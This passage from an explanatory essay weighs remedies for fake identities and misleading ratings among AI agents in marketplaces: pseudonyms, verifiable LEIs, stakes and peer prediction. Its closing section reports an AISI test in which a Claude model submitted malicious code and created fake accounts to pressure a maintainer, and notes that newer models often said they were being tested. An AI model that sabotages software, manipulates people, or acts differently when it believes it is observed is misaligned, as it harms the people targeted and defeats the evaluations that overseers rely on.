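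In their model, these pseudonyms restore almost complete cooperation without dues or fees that keep poor players out. However, the issuer has to know everyone's real identity, and a cheat can still borrow or buy other people's identities. The issuer may also be able to guess who owns a pseudonym if it is used immediately.

Agents that work for companies could use a legal identity. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation in financial transactions. GLEIF, the foundation that manages the system, also has a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on GLEIF's proposal to use it for payments by agents, so that others can check who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. The buyer of a bad review would then know which company to complain to or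 sue. Someone who wanted 100 fake reviewers would have to set up 100 organisations, which is possible but costs far more than opening 100 accounts and leaves a paper trail.

The Agent Name Service, a proposed directory modelled on the domain name system, would link each agent's name to a digital certificate. How well this would limit fake accounts depends on what the certificate's issuer checks. If a certificate shows only that someone controls a web domain, a cheat can get another by buying another domain, often for about $10 a year. Neither a certificate nor an LEI shows that an agent does good work.

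All these remedies have costs for honest users:

| Remedy | Newcomers | Privacy | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scales and medians | Almost no cost | No cost | Someone has to define the scales |
| Ratings only after payment | Free trials earn no ratings | Public payments can reveal a buyer's suppliers | Clients need a supported payment method |
| Stake | They must lock up money before they have earned any | Little cost | Wealthy users have an advantage, and someone has to judge disputes |
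| AgentValve | New sellers have to pay a fee for their first link of trust | Payments and links of trust are public | TrustRoots control the first links |
| Soulbound tokens | They can't buy an established identity | A single account builds up a permanent public history | Owners can't easily change accounts |
| One pseudonym per person | They must prove their identity once | Little cost if the issuer can't link the pseudonym to the person | Everyone has to trust the issuer |
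| Legal identity | They must register and pass checks | The agent's owner is public | Anonymous developers and people without a company may be shut out |

The right remedy probably depends on the job. Checking the company behind an agent isn't worthwhile for a $1 translation, but a bank that lets an agent move money would want to know who is legally responsible for the agent.

### When honest ratings mislead

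Ratings from different, honest clients can still mislead buyers if the owner has since replaced the model behind the agent, and none of the remedies above prevents this. Attestation could help if each rating included a commitment to the model, prompt and tools used for the job, because buyers could then ignore ratings of older versions.

However, every update would reset the agent's ratings to zero. If an agent does 20 jobs a month and its owner updates it monthly, no version will have more than 20 ratings. Even 20 successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of achieving them.

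A buyer could give less weight to ratings of earlier versions, but would have to guess how much each update changed the agent. The agent's owner may not know either if the update came from the model's provider.

Selling an identity causes a similar problem, because the new owner inherits trust it did not earn. Friedman and Resnick mention an economic model by Tadelis in which skilled sellers pass their names on to less skilled ones, so a good name becomes a weaker signal of skill but keeps some value. In AgentValve, an identity that honest agents trust with $500 could be worth up to $500 to a cheat who plans to steal the money and disappear.

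Raters may also be unable to judge the work, as with a code review that reports no bugs. Clients who do notice a problem may hesitate to report it, and rewarding them for agreeing with other raters makes this worse. Loiseau gives an example in which an agent is equally likely to be good, satisfying 85% of its clients, or bad, satisfying 45%. A client who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next client will be satisfied, so a client who wants to agree with the next one will report a good experience.

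A method called peer prediction rewards clients for reporting honestly. It uses each client's report to forecast what another client will say, for example a 71% chance of satisfaction after a good report and 54% after a bad one. The client is paid more the better the forecast fits the other client's actual report. If the others are honest, a client earns the most on average by reporting honestly too. But it is also stable for everyone to always report a good experience, and a group of fake accounts could easily settle on that. The method also can't help if all the clients honestly believe that bad work was good.

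Finally, an agent that behaves well in small jobs may not behave well when more is at stake. An owner could complete 200 honest reviews at $5 each to win one contract worth $5,000, then take the money and leave. AgentValve would limit this theft to the trust the agent had built up. But it limits only payments, not the damage a buyer could suffer by relying on a false review.

The model may also behave badly without instruction from its owner. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person,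 it attacked just as often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately.

Either an agent or its owner can therefore create Sybil identities, and a legal identity would help establish who is responsible in either case. A record of routine code reviews would probably have given little warning of this behaviour. Tests that resemble the high-stakes job would be better evidence. However, newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. A buyer can't be sure that a model will behave as well when it treats the job as real.
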